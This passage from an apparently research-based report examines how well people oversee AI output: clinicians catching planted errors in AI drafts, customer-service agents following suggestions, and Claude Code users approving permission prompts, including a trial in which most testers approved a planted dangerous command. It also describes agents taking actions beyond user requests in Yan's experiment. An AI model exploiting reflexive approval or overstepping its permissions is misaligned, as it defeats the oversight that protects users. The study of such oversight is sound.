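A larger dataset suggests that clinicians add and delete sentences more often than they reword them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 sections of notes with their drafts. Clinicians deleted about 216,000 sentences, inserted 166,000 and replaced 53,000, so replacements made up 12% of these edits. Correcting a wrong dose would normally count as a replacement. Some deletions also remove errors, such as a symptom the patient never had, but many probably just shorten the note.

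For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the Irvine team also asked 30 clinicians why they edit. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read.

The accuracy problems could be serious. In one case, the software recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Other edits protect the doctor. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying that a patient doesn't have lupus, in case the diagnosis later proves wrong.

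People can make the same edit for different reasons, and an edit log doesn't distinguish between them. A doctor who changes "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes" may be correcting software that stated her guess as fact, which would be evidence that she compared the draft with what she had said. Or she may add "likely" to every diagnosis for legal reasons, a habit that could require little thought about this patient.

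### The editing a draft would need

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth estimated how much editing unedited drafts would need. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, they had language models draft replies to patients' messages and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the draft.

Their method splits the clinician's reply into sentences and uses another language model to look for matching content in the draft. Let M be the amount of matching content, A the amount the clinician would have to add and D the amount she would have to delete. The score, called edit-F1, is

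edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D).

Suppose the draft has four sentences, the clinician's reply has three, and one sentence matches (M = 1). The clinician has then added two sentences (A = 2) and deleted three (D = 3), so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 29% reduction in editing, assuming that adding and deleting take equal effort.

That reduction is measured against deleting all four sentences of the draft and writing all three of the reply, which takes seven steps. Keeping the matching sentence reduces this to five. A doctor who starts with a blank reply only has to write three sentences, so if every step is assumed to take equally long, as in this measure, the draft makes her work longer. But deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, so she may still save time.

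The best commercial model in the tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26. On average, its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of their content matched the clinician's reply. A doctor who wanted her own version would therefore have to delete about four fifths of the draft.

Bad drafting may not explain most of this mismatch. For 40 messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and scored each clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another. These replies averaged 0.24, slightly below Gemini's score. The clinicians agreed much more about which topics to cover, scoring 0.62 to Gemini's 0.64. Two competent clinicians can evidently answer the same patient quite differently, so a low score is weak evidence that a draft is wrong.

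A doctor may also be happy to send a reply she wouldn't have written. Edit-F1 estimates how far a draft is from what she would have written on her own, not how much of it she would change if she saw it. In Fu and colleagues' letter-writing experiment, for example, when people had full drafts, most of the text they sent came from the software.

Reports of the Dartmouth study have blurred this distinction. The urgent-care journal JUCM headlined its report *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, but no clinician in the study rewrote a draft, and the hospital didn't allow the researchers' models to answer live messages. Dartmouth's own news article says that a physician "replaced" one of the AI's suggestions, but it also describes measuring doctors' actual editing time as future work. The study that Xi summarises, by contrast, examined changes that doctors had made to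 real drafts.

In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. By the Dartmouth measure, the draft needed a substantial rewrite. But the advice about diet is plausible, and a doctor who was short of time might have sent the draft unchanged, with an edit distance of zero, without thinking to ask about pregnancy.

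## Doctors tested with errors planted in AI drafts

Hospital logs seldom show which drafts were wrong, but researchers know which ones are if they plant the errors themselves. They give a doctor a draft with, for example, the wrong dose, let the doctor edit it, and check whether the sent message still contains that dose. This directly measures how often doctors catch the errors, whatever else they change.

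### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to a news account, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited AI drafts answering 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth discussed stomach viruses when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

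A second account, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error. Only five physicians flagged the child's case. A third account, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, reports that physicians missed 66.6% of the errors on average and that one physician corrected all four drafts. That physician may not have been unusually careful. If all 20 had the same one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one would catch all four.

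Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, for a total of 80 reviews. Physicians left the error in during about 54 of those reviews, and in about 32 of the 54 they sent the draft unchanged. In the remaining reviews, an estimated 22 or just over a quarter of all 80, they edited the draft but didn't fix the error.

Physicians therefore edited about 48 of the 80 faulty drafts (60%) but corrected the error in about 26 (roughly a third). Someone with only the edit log might conclude that they had caught as many as 60% of the errors, because the log wouldn't show that the error survived in nearly half of the faulty drafts they edited.

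Some of the 22 edits may have been partial corrections, since epocrates describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed". A physician who added "call us if he gets worse" to the reply about stomach viruses may have sensed something was wrong, but the child needed urgent care. Other edits may have changed only the wording. Neither kind of edit shows that the physician recognised the error.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one uncorrected error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Their ratings had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a hospital that judged its reviewing by a survey like this would get reassuring answers from people who had missed most of the errors.

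Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving some physicians more faulty drafts than others. Tiredness or a tendency to see one's own opinion in a plausible draft could also explain the result.

### Oncology replies written twice

It is hard to tell how much the drafts influenced the physicians without a record of what they would have written themselves. Chen, Guevara and colleagues collected such a record for *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024). At a Boston hospital in 2023, six cancer doctors each answered 26 questions from invented patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same questions.

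The researchers asked the doctors to judge the drafts but planted no errors in them. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctor thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. Two doctors rated 56 of the 100 drafts and one doctor rated each of the others, so the 11 severe-harm ratings could refer to 6 to 11 drafts.

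TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* also reports that 58% of the drafts needed no editing and that 82.1% were safe. Since 42% needed editing and only about 18% were unsafe, at least 24% were safe but still needed changes. Doctors therefore wanted more than half of the edits for reasons other than safety.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited replies. Chen and colleagues sorted the content into ten categories, such as advice on self-care and instructions to come in. The edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts, and a clearly different mix from the doctors' own replies. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination.

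The doctors also agreed with each other more when they worked from drafts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 when writing alone and 0.52 when editing drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors were adopting the software's assessment of the patient, not just its wording.

This comparison is good evidence that the drafts changed what doctors told patients, because the same doctors had already answered the same questions without them. It is weaker evidence of careless review, because the researchers had asked for clinically acceptable replies, and a doctor can accept useful self-care advice that she hadn't had time to type. The comparison also combines all the replies, so it doesn't show whether doctors corrected the few dangerous drafts.

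### Some errors are easier to catch

The detection rate of one third comes from four particular errors, and other studies have found very different rates. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. The researchers searched the drafts for errors, which serves the same purpose as planting them. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied.

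*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer trial with real patients. Researchers randomly assigned children leaving an emergency department to have their documents written from the usual templates or drafted by AI. The final analysis included 58 AI drafts. In the radiology study, *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reports and compared how well trainee doctors and software found them.

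| Study | Text reviewed | Error | Caught by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | Four planted errors | 25–35% for each error |
| Song and colleagues | Emergency discharge notes | Invented splint and dressing | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Trial described by Yesil | Children's discharge documents | Unsupported additions | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Trial described by Yesil | Children's discharge documents | Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 (27%) |
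| Shen and colleagues | Radiology reports | Critical omissions | 25% and 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiology reports | Other errors | 33% |

In the children's trial, clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. This is the clearest contrast because both rates come from the same department and the same drafts. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or morphine sulphate, and either can look plausible in a medical document. An invented splint is easier to spot because it conflicts with what the doctor remembers.

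The trial also supports the finding that errors can remain in edited drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations remained. None of the final records had a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%.

The Seoul result of five out of six is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. It concerns a single invented item, a splint. The physicians had already written up the same cases by hand, with only an hour's break between sessions, so many would have remembered that there was no splint. The one physician who left the splint in was the least experienced.

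Experience also mattered in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested readings that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

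Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, even though omissions ought to be especially hard to catch. This may be because the missing warnings concerned symptoms that the patients had described, so a doctor who read the patient's message carefully could notice that the draft ignored them. The study, with 20 physicians and two errors of each kind, was also too small to detect a moderate difference.

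Fox and colleagues found that planting an omission is difficult because clinical notes repeat the same facts. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. They then tested language models on finding errors in notes. The models were much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions, which they detected little better than by guessing. Asking a model to list the facts from the consultation and check each one against the note helped, but the best method still found only 37% of the notes with omissions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a second AI will catch omissions that its doctors miss.

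### What doctors get wrong without a draft

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians answering the same messages without drafts. Even without a draft, a physician who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance might have given outdated advice, and some might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The experiment shows that review failed to stop the errors, but not how many of them the drafts caused.

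In the Seoul study, Song and colleagues found omissions in six of the 50 drafts, then checked the notes that each of the six physicians had written by hand for those six cases. In 21 of the 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item as the draft. Either the item wasn't important or doctors often forget it, so it would be unfair to blame the draft alone.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing drafts from the language model GPT-4o. They left 110 of 144 drafts (76%) unchanged. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times and answers edited from drafts as harmful 7 times.

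So even when doctors send many drafts unedited, the messages can be safer than those doctors write alone. The drafts were mostly accurate, and their greater length may have helped their ratings. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, about a quarter of the length of the edited ones, so they had less room for warnings.

The time doctors spent on the drafts suggests that many did read them. They spent an average of 50 seconds on edited drafts and 28 seconds on all drafts, so they must have spent about 21 seconds on unedited ones. A typical draft had roughly 60 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read. Because these times are averages, doctors could still have sent some drafts almost immediately.

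Doctors who read a draft and left it unchanged didn't always agree with it. One doctor noticed that a draft told patients to wait one week before washing their hair. He said he would have told them two, but he left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong".

Whether drafts reduce errors overall depends on how often they are wrong, as well as on how well doctors check them. Let e be the share of messages with an error when doctors write alone. With drafts, the share is q(1 − d), assuming that editing adds no new errors. Drafts therefore reduce the number of faulty messages when

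q(1 − d) < e.

Even if doctors catch only a third of the errors in AI drafts, using drafts reduces errors as long as the drafts' error rate is less than 1.5 times the doctors' own. For example, if doctors make an error in 4 of every 100 messages they write alone, drafts would reduce errors as long as fewer than 6 in 100 were faulty. This counts all errors equally, though, and missing a child's diabetic emergency is much worse than misspelling a medicine.

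Wrong drafts can also lead doctors to make errors they wouldn't have made alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below its usual level. AI drafts could therefore improve messages on average and still harm the patients whose drafts were wrong.

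In a pilot at NYU Langone Health covering 100 hospital admissions, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. But senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Polished writing may have made the trainees less inclined to look for mistakes.

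### From the simulation to a real inbox

Twenty physicians is a small sample. For an error that 7 of 20 caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 15% and 59%, and even at 59%, about two in five doctors would miss it. The small number of errors is a bigger limitation. Four errors can't represent everything that might be wrong with a draft, and the children's trial shows how much the detection rate depends on the error.

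The patients were also invented. With a real patient, a family doctor may know which medicine the patient takes, can look it up if the draft seems odd, and has more reason to be careful because someone could be hurt. These differences could explain some missed errors, but they are a weaker explanation in the case of the child with diabetic ketoacidosis, whose symptoms Medical Economics describes as textbook signs. On the other hand, doctors who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than they do at the end of a long day.

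About 22% of the drafts in the experiment had a planted error. Whether that is unusually high depends on what counts as an error. In the Davis pilot, doctors found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the drafted notes they rated. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, cites another study in which 9 of 11 discharge summaries contained an error of some kind. If serious errors are rarer in practice than in the experiment, doctors may be less alert to them and could catch fewer than a third.

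Reviewers can do much better when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who check dictation expect mistakes, and some mistakes are obvious nonsense. Reviewers have neither advantage when an AI draft is fluent and usually right.

Biro's physicians also had to review every draft, whereas hospital staff often write their own reply instead. At Stanford, the drafts that staff used had fewer reported errors than the ones they discarded, so some faulty drafts never reach the editing stage. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how many errors reach patients, even if it accurately measures how often doctors correct a faulty draft once they start editing it.

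A hospital could settle much of this by planting errors in the AI drafts in its own inbox, as long as the software held back any message that still contained one. Estimating a detection rate of one third to within ten percentage points would take roughly 85 faulty drafts. If 1 draft in 50 had a planted error, staff would have to review about 4,300 drafts to see that many. In five weeks, staff at Stanford answered more than twice that number of messages with a draft available, though they started from the draft in only about one reply in seven.

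## Customer-service agents who follow suggested answers

Customer-service agents may see hundreds of suggested answers a week. Their employers track their speed and customer satisfaction, but neither measures how closely an agent read a particular suggestion. In one large study, the suggestions sometimes disappeared without warning, and how agents coped gives some idea of whether they had been reading them.

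*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents at a large software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats that typically took 40 minutes. The company introduced a tool built on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 of the agents used it during the study. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore what it offered. Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by an average of 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3.

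### What counts as following a suggestion

Brynjolfsson and colleagues define adherence as the share of suggestions an agent adopts, excluding messages for which the tool made no suggestion. The tool's maker counted a suggestion as adopted if the agent copied it or typed something very similar.

Adherence differs from a sent-as-is rate. It includes suggestions that agents retype by hand, which a count of clicks would leave out, but also messages they would have written anyway. Many agents could have typed one of the tool's suggestions, "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", without looking at it. Like Wisconsin's "nearly identical" category, adherence can also include corrected messages, such as a long set of instructions in which the agent changed one wrong setting.

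Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of agents' monthly figures ran from 23% to 50%. An agent who received 1,000 suggestions in a month counts only 1.5 times as much in the average as one who received 100, so 38% isn't the share of all suggestions that agents adopted. Adherence varied about as much within teams as between them, so a few enthusiastic managers can't explain the spread.

Agents with over a year in the job initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the gap closed within five months. The one-third of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month started below 20% and raised their rate by more than half over the same five months. The one-third who followed the most stayed just above 50%.

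Rising adherence could mean that the suggestions were good or that agents checked them less. It could also mean that agents had learned to write like the tool, since a message they typed themselves counts as adherence if it closely matches the suggestion. Some evidence supports this last explanation. After the tool arrived, the least skilled agents' messages became more like those of the most skilled, whose chats had carried extra weight in the tool's training.

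The most skilled agents began following the tool's suggestions more often, and their adherence rose as fast as everyone else's, although the tool slightly lowered their customers' satisfaction and the share of problems they solved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of these agents may have relied on the tool too much, because accepting an adequate answer is easier than writing a better one. An agent who accepts an adequate answer may still have read it and agreed with it, like the judges in Robertson and colleagues' study who would send a reply even though they could improve it.

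Productivity rose by 10% among the fifth of agents who followed suggestions least often in their first month and by nearly 25% among the fifth who followed them most often. This doesn't show that the second group read the suggestions more carefully, because pasting answers unread would also shorten chats. The relationship was clearest for speed and less consistent for problems solved and customer satisfaction. The researchers also caution that agents who chose to follow the tool may have differed in other ways.

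The 10% gain among agents who followed the fewest suggestions may have come partly from suggestions they read but didn't copy, or from the linked documents.

### When the suggestions disappeared

If an agent has pasted suggestions for three months without reading them and the tool then fails, she should be no faster than before she had it, and she may be slower from lack of practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research in which people who followed GPS directions learned less about navigating than people who used a map.

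The tool occasionally failed for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers used the AI company's records to identify the largest outages and compared the length of chats during those outages with the length of chats before agents had the tool.

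When the tool was working, chats were about 10–15% shorter than before its introduction. During outages they were 15–25% shorter, so agents kept their gains without the suggestions. The drop may have looked larger during outages because they were too rare for a precise estimate, or because customers asked different questions during them. These explanations are more likely than agents being faster without the tool.

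The gains during outages also grew with time. One month after getting the tool, agents were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely at the start handled chats much faster during outages, while those who had often departed from them showed no improvement, even after months of access.

This is good evidence against purely passive acceptance, because agents who hadn't absorbed the suggestions would have had nothing to remember when the tool failed. Time on the job doesn't easily explain the result either, since the agents who rarely followed suggestions had also worked for months. However, agents chose how closely to follow the tool. Those who followed it most may have been keener to learn and might have improved for other reasons.

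Retained skill doesn't show that agents checked every message, because they could have learned from checking only a small share. At 2.5 chats an hour and 40 hours a week, an agent handles about 1,300 chats in three months. If she read the suggestions carefully in only one chat in ten, she would have about 130 chats to learn from.

An agent could also learn from a suggestion after sending it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned partly by seeing how customers responded. Suppose an agent hurriedly sends a suggested question about whether caps lock is on, and the customer replies that this was the problem. She will probably remember to ask next time, even though she didn't check the question before sending it.

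The outage data also measure speed, not accuracy, because the researchers didn't know which individual chats had solved the customer's problem. An agent who had learned an outdated instruction from the tool could repeat it just as quickly during an outage. An agent who has learned more can recognise more errors, but only if she reads the suggestions.

### One-click answers at Taobao

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted edited and unedited suggestions separately. In early 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba ran a four-week experiment on its shopping site, Taobao, with 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. It gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random. At the start of a chat about a refund or an exchange, for example, the assistant wrote one line identifying the problem and another proposing a solution. Agents could send the text with one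 click, copy and edit it, or ignore it.

Agents sent a suggestion unchanged in 17.1% of chats and edited one in 4.4%, so they made no edits in about 80% of the chats in which they used a suggestion. Some agents (17.9%) never used the assistant, while 6.2% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, use of unchanged suggestions rose steadily, while use of edited ones stayed about the same.

Because Ni and colleagues had no direct record of which suggestions were wrong, they compared the type of problem in each suggestion with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that didn't. The overall rate was 21.5%, so about 35% of all suggestions must have been mismatches, compared with about 31% of those that agents used. Agents' choices therefore reduced the share of mismatches only slightly. At Stanford, by contrast,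 the drafts that staff used had fewer than half as many reported errors as the ones they discarded.

But many mismatches may have been harmless. The researchers classified suggestions by keywords, and any they couldn't classify counted as mismatches. Except on a customer's first contact, so did generic lines such as "How may I help you?", which can be good replies. Agents may have corrected some of the other mismatched suggestions before sending them. The measure can also miss real errors, because an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have recorded the same wrong category at the end.

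Agents took an average of six to eight seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. In that time, they could read two short lines but do little more than glance at the customer's order.

Access to the assistant raised average customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale and had no measurable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The second result is mildly reassuring, since a wrong answer should bring some customers back. But 38% of chats led to a repeat contact anyway, and the estimated effect of using the suggestions could be off by nearly two percentage points in either direction, so some harm could have gone undetected.

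Agents whose earlier ratings were in the top fifth received lower ratings once they had the assistant, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. These agents used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth, so careless acceptance of its suggestions is unlikely to explain the decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these agents handled several chats at once.

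The fall in ratings may also be partly regression to the mean, since people picked for an unusually good month tend to do worse in the next one. For the same reason, the lowest-rated agents would tend to improve even without the assistant. Their average rose 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the researchers estimate that the assistant raised it by 0.81. The estimate therefore seems to have removed very little of the improvement that would have happened anyway.

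### What agents gain by checking

Managers at the American software company estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of an agent's pay. Agents earned them by meeting targets such as the number of chats per hour or the share of problems solved. They therefore had a financial reason to send suggestions quickly, but also to avoid sending bad ones.

When only speed counts, the value of checking depends on how often suggestions are wrong. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and always finds any error, and an error that gets through adds five minutes to the chat. If one suggestion in five is wrong, checking prevents an average of 60 seconds of delay per suggestion, which is more than the 30 seconds it takes. If one in twenty is wrong, it prevents only 15 seconds, so skipping the check is faster. Better suggestions can therefore make checking slower than skipping it, even for an agent who knows exactly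 how often they are wrong. If the customer discovers the mistake the next day and reaches a colleague, the first agent loses no time.

Customer ratings only partly make up for this. At Taobao, customers rated about 15% of chats, and did so after the chat ended, when they might not yet know whether the answer was right. The assistant raised ratings without reducing repeat contacts, so customers evidently liked something about these chats other than a better chance of a solution. Counting repeat contacts against the agent who gave the first answer would reward checking more directly, but it would also penalise agents for problems they had no power to solve.

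What agents say they do when busy doesn't fully match the logs. In a survey five months after the experiment, 66.9% of 834 Taobao agents said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy. During the experiment, however, agents used it slightly less when they had more chats open. Their habits may have changed by the time of the survey, or they may have misremembered. Wenker similarly found that hurried office workers clicked on fewer suggestions.

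In a second Taobao experiment, in August 2024, an AI answered some customers by itself while agents supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11,069 of these chats. The agents took over on their own initiative in 12.3% of them. Monitoring software prompted them to step in in another 52.7%, usually because the AI couldn't handle the request, and the AI finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

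In chats that the AI could handle, agents with the system received average ratings 0.41 points lower than agents without it, but their customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Chats that the AI finished alone were rated 0.86 points lower than similar chats with human agents, again with no clear difference in repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to how the AI communicates. If they are right, a bad rating is only weak evidence that a supervisor missed a mistake.

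Taobao paid supervisors for each of these chats whether or not they stepped in, so taking over meant more work for the same pay. For chats they handled entirely themselves, their pay also depended on a quality score, and their ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the attention the AI freed up, but the pay rules also gave supervisors a reason to give that attention to their own chats. When a supervisor left the AI to finish alone, she may have been following the chat and found nothing wrong, or been busy with another customer.

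## Approval prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent writes software for a developer and runs commands on the developer's computer. Before it runs a command or changes a file, it may ask for permission. The developer clicks to allow or refuse, much as Dana's property manager sends or rejects a draft. Allowing the action is like sending the draft unchanged.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explained why new sessions on most subscription plans would stop doing so from 14 August. Instead, an automated check would review each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. The announcement includes both an approval rate from real use and a detection rate from an experiment, which together show how little can be learned from the approval rate alone.

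### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve by reflex. But it also thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. Careful and careless reviewers would then have almost the same approval rate, as they would with good drafts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, refusing every dangerous one lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

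The 97% also covers only the prompts that people saw. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. People therefore looked at and approved less than 97% of all the agent's actions, and those who still see every prompt may be more cautious than other users.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, compared with a later rate of 97%. If prompts were counted the same way for both rates, refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

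Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything the agent proposes. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than single commands, because a plan gives a developer much more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

People's own accounts of how they handle prompts are also inconclusive. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with respondents able to choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

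### One dangerous command per session

For Anthropic's experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a "clearly dangerous command" in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

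The announcement doesn't define "clearly dangerous" any further for the trial. According to the announcement, the automated check is aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Each tester saw one planted command, and some sessions had more than 50 prompts, so dangerous commands were rare.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

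| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 13.6% is a direct estimate of these testers' detection rate, which can't be inferred from the 97%. Most of them were not checking closely enough to stop a dangerous command. They did worse than the physicians who reviewed drafts with planted errors and caught about a third. With over a thousand testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way.

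Some of the testers must have been reading at least some of the prompts, though. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as rarely as Claude Code's users do (3%), they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one.

The share of dangerous commands they stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later figure may be lower partly because quick clickers made up more of those still being tested.

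The table also shows that human review after the check would have added little. If testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the check allowed, and had made the same decisions, they would have stopped six of them, raising the detection rate from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%.

The announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the check blocked in the trial. Without that number, the 89% detection rate doesn't show how well the check distinguishes harmful commands from harmless ones, since a check that blocked everything would detect 100% and be useless. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, so the check does let most work through.

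### Whether the result applies to real work

Anthropic had an interest in this result. It sells Claude Code, it was announcing the removal of the prompts, and it reports in the same article that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. The independent developer Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approvals don't make people safer. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about protection from malicious instructions.

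The testers also had little to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A tester who approved a destructive command on a study machine might have refused it on her own computer. The 13.6% could therefore be too low for real projects, although people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

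Higher stakes don't guarantee closer review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven kinds of action, these 65 reported approving requests without close review more often than the other developers did. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% reported approving some kinds of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

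Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the trial's result, but users had chosen which type of approval to use, and the two groups may have had different tasks. The systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions among those with the automated check, which alone would lower its percentage.

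People checked much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

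Several differences could explain why they did much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had reason to stay alert. The day was short, and the prompts described each action in ordinary language. Yan's unwanted actions were also milder, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants who approved these actions may have read the request and liked the idea.

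But people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Another group in Yan's experiment set its own rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked each time. When the assistant asked about 56 actions that participants had said it should never take, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or may not have thought about the request long enough to remember their objection.

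### Interrupting instead of approving

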